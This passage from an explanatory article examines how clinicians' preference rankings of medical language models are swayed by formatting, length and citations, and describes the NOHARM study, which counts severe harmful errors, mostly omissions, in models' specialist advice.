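Because the researchers standardised the differences, an effect of 0.631 means that one standard deviation more bold text went with 1.9 times the odds of winning. Lists went with lower odds. Length no longer had a clear effect once the model included the other features, although the interval still allows a modest one. Long answers usually contain more bold text, so the formatting estimates may include part of the effect of length.

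Wu and colleagues conclude that style hardly affected the ranking, because the models' ratings with and without the style adjustment correlate at 0.96. But the adjustment lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's rating by 46 points, moving it from first place to third, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 50. If the ratings follow the usual chess convention, Gemini's expected share of wins over Claude falls from about 81% to 72%. Clinicians still preferred Gemini to Claude, but some of its lead may have come from presentation.

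Controlling for style also doesn't make a ranking a measure of accuracy. A fluent answer with an error that nobody notices would keep its high rating. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians could favour persuasive but incorrect answers.

### When length is useful

An answer may be longer because it includes more useful information. If one answer recommends an MRI scan and another also recommends an EEG and gives advice about driving, the second is both longer and better. Adjusting its score for length would remove part of its real advantage. A clinician who prefers it may be responding to the extra advice, as many MedArena users seemed to be when they gave depth and detail as their reason.

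Judges can also favor a longer answer when the extra length adds nothing useful. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which language models judging answers gave long ones high scores even after researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions. A clinician would presumably notice an answer about the wrong disease, but might not notice that three paragraphs of correct background were useless.

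Clinicians may pick one answer in a comparison but want to send a different one to a patient. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited a language model's draft answers to patients' questions, shortening them from 356 characters to 264 on average. The longer answers tended to be more complete but took more effort to review. Some doctors also left advice alone if it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have advised something else. A system could therefore win comparisons with long, thorough answers and still make more work for the doctors who use it.

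Zhao and colleagues correct for length by lowering the scores of answers longer than a reference length and raising those of shorter ones. The reference is the median length of the ten systems' answers, which was 1,151 characters for the standardised clinical scenarios. This discourages padding, but a fixed reference length is too generous for simple questions and too strict for complicated ones. An organiser could instead publish scores with and without the correction. If a system leads in both, as OpenEvidence did whether its answers were longer or shorter, length is unlikely to be the main reason.

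Citations can make both right and wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model's help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, the rate at which physicians adopted correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but the rate at which they resisted incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. Showing citations in a comparison lets clinicians check the sources, but it could also raise the score of a system that attaches good references to bad conclusions.

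### Counting harmful errors directly

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured potential harm without asking anyone which answer they preferred. (This is a different Wu from the one who led the MedArena study.) They chose 100 real consultations at Stanford, ten in each of ten specialties, in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. They changed details to keep the patients anonymous. Specialists then approved ten variations of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an addition to the patient's medical history.

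For each case, the researchers listed actions that a doctor might take, 4,249 in total across all cases. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A rating of 7 or above meant that a good answer should recommend the action, and a rating of 3 or below meant that it should not. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

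In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction. Its plan was detailed and orderly, with instructions on how often to check her vital signs. Someone who didn't know the guidance on such reactions might well have preferred it.

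The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Giving no advice would have had that potential in 37% of cases, more than with any of the systems. A net preference score can't show how a system compares with harmless advice or with no advice, because it has no fixed point for either.

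More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or warning, rather than bad recommendations. This is the best reason to treat clinicians' preference for complete answers as more than a matter of style. The safest systems did not succeed simply by writing more, since their ranking hardly changed when the NOHARM study penalised answers longer than the longest expert reference.

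The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no statistically significant differences between them. Physicians in the Real-POCQi comparison likewise preferred a specialised clinical tool to general-purpose models. But preference and safety may have diverged for OpenAI's models. When the NOHARM researchers asked for a complete plan in about 200 words, GPT-5.4 was the strongest general model they had tested by April 2026. Two months later, physicians ranked its successor, GPT-5.5, last on all five dimensions. The two studies used different questions, model versions and instructions, so their results don't directly contradict each other. GPT-5.5's short default answers may also have left out things it would have included if asked, since instructions to be complete improved the general models' results.

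The harm figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and did nothing else, not what happened to patients. A language model marked the answers, and it often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. The model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 versus 0.78). Most of the experts worked at academic hospitals, where practice may differ from that in a rural clinic. The questions were difficult ones for specialists, so the harm rates shouldn't be applied to everyday questions.

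The same paper gives a reason to doubt that clinicians would notice the omissions on their own. In a randomised experiment, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, with or without AI tools. Those with access to AI wrote better plans on average, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Physicians who pass over useful advice in front of them may also not notice when an answer leaves it out. Seeing several answers side by side helps only if at least one includes the missing step. In cases where an omission could be serious, an organiser can have specialists list the essential actions in advance, then check every answer against the list after the clinicians make their picks.
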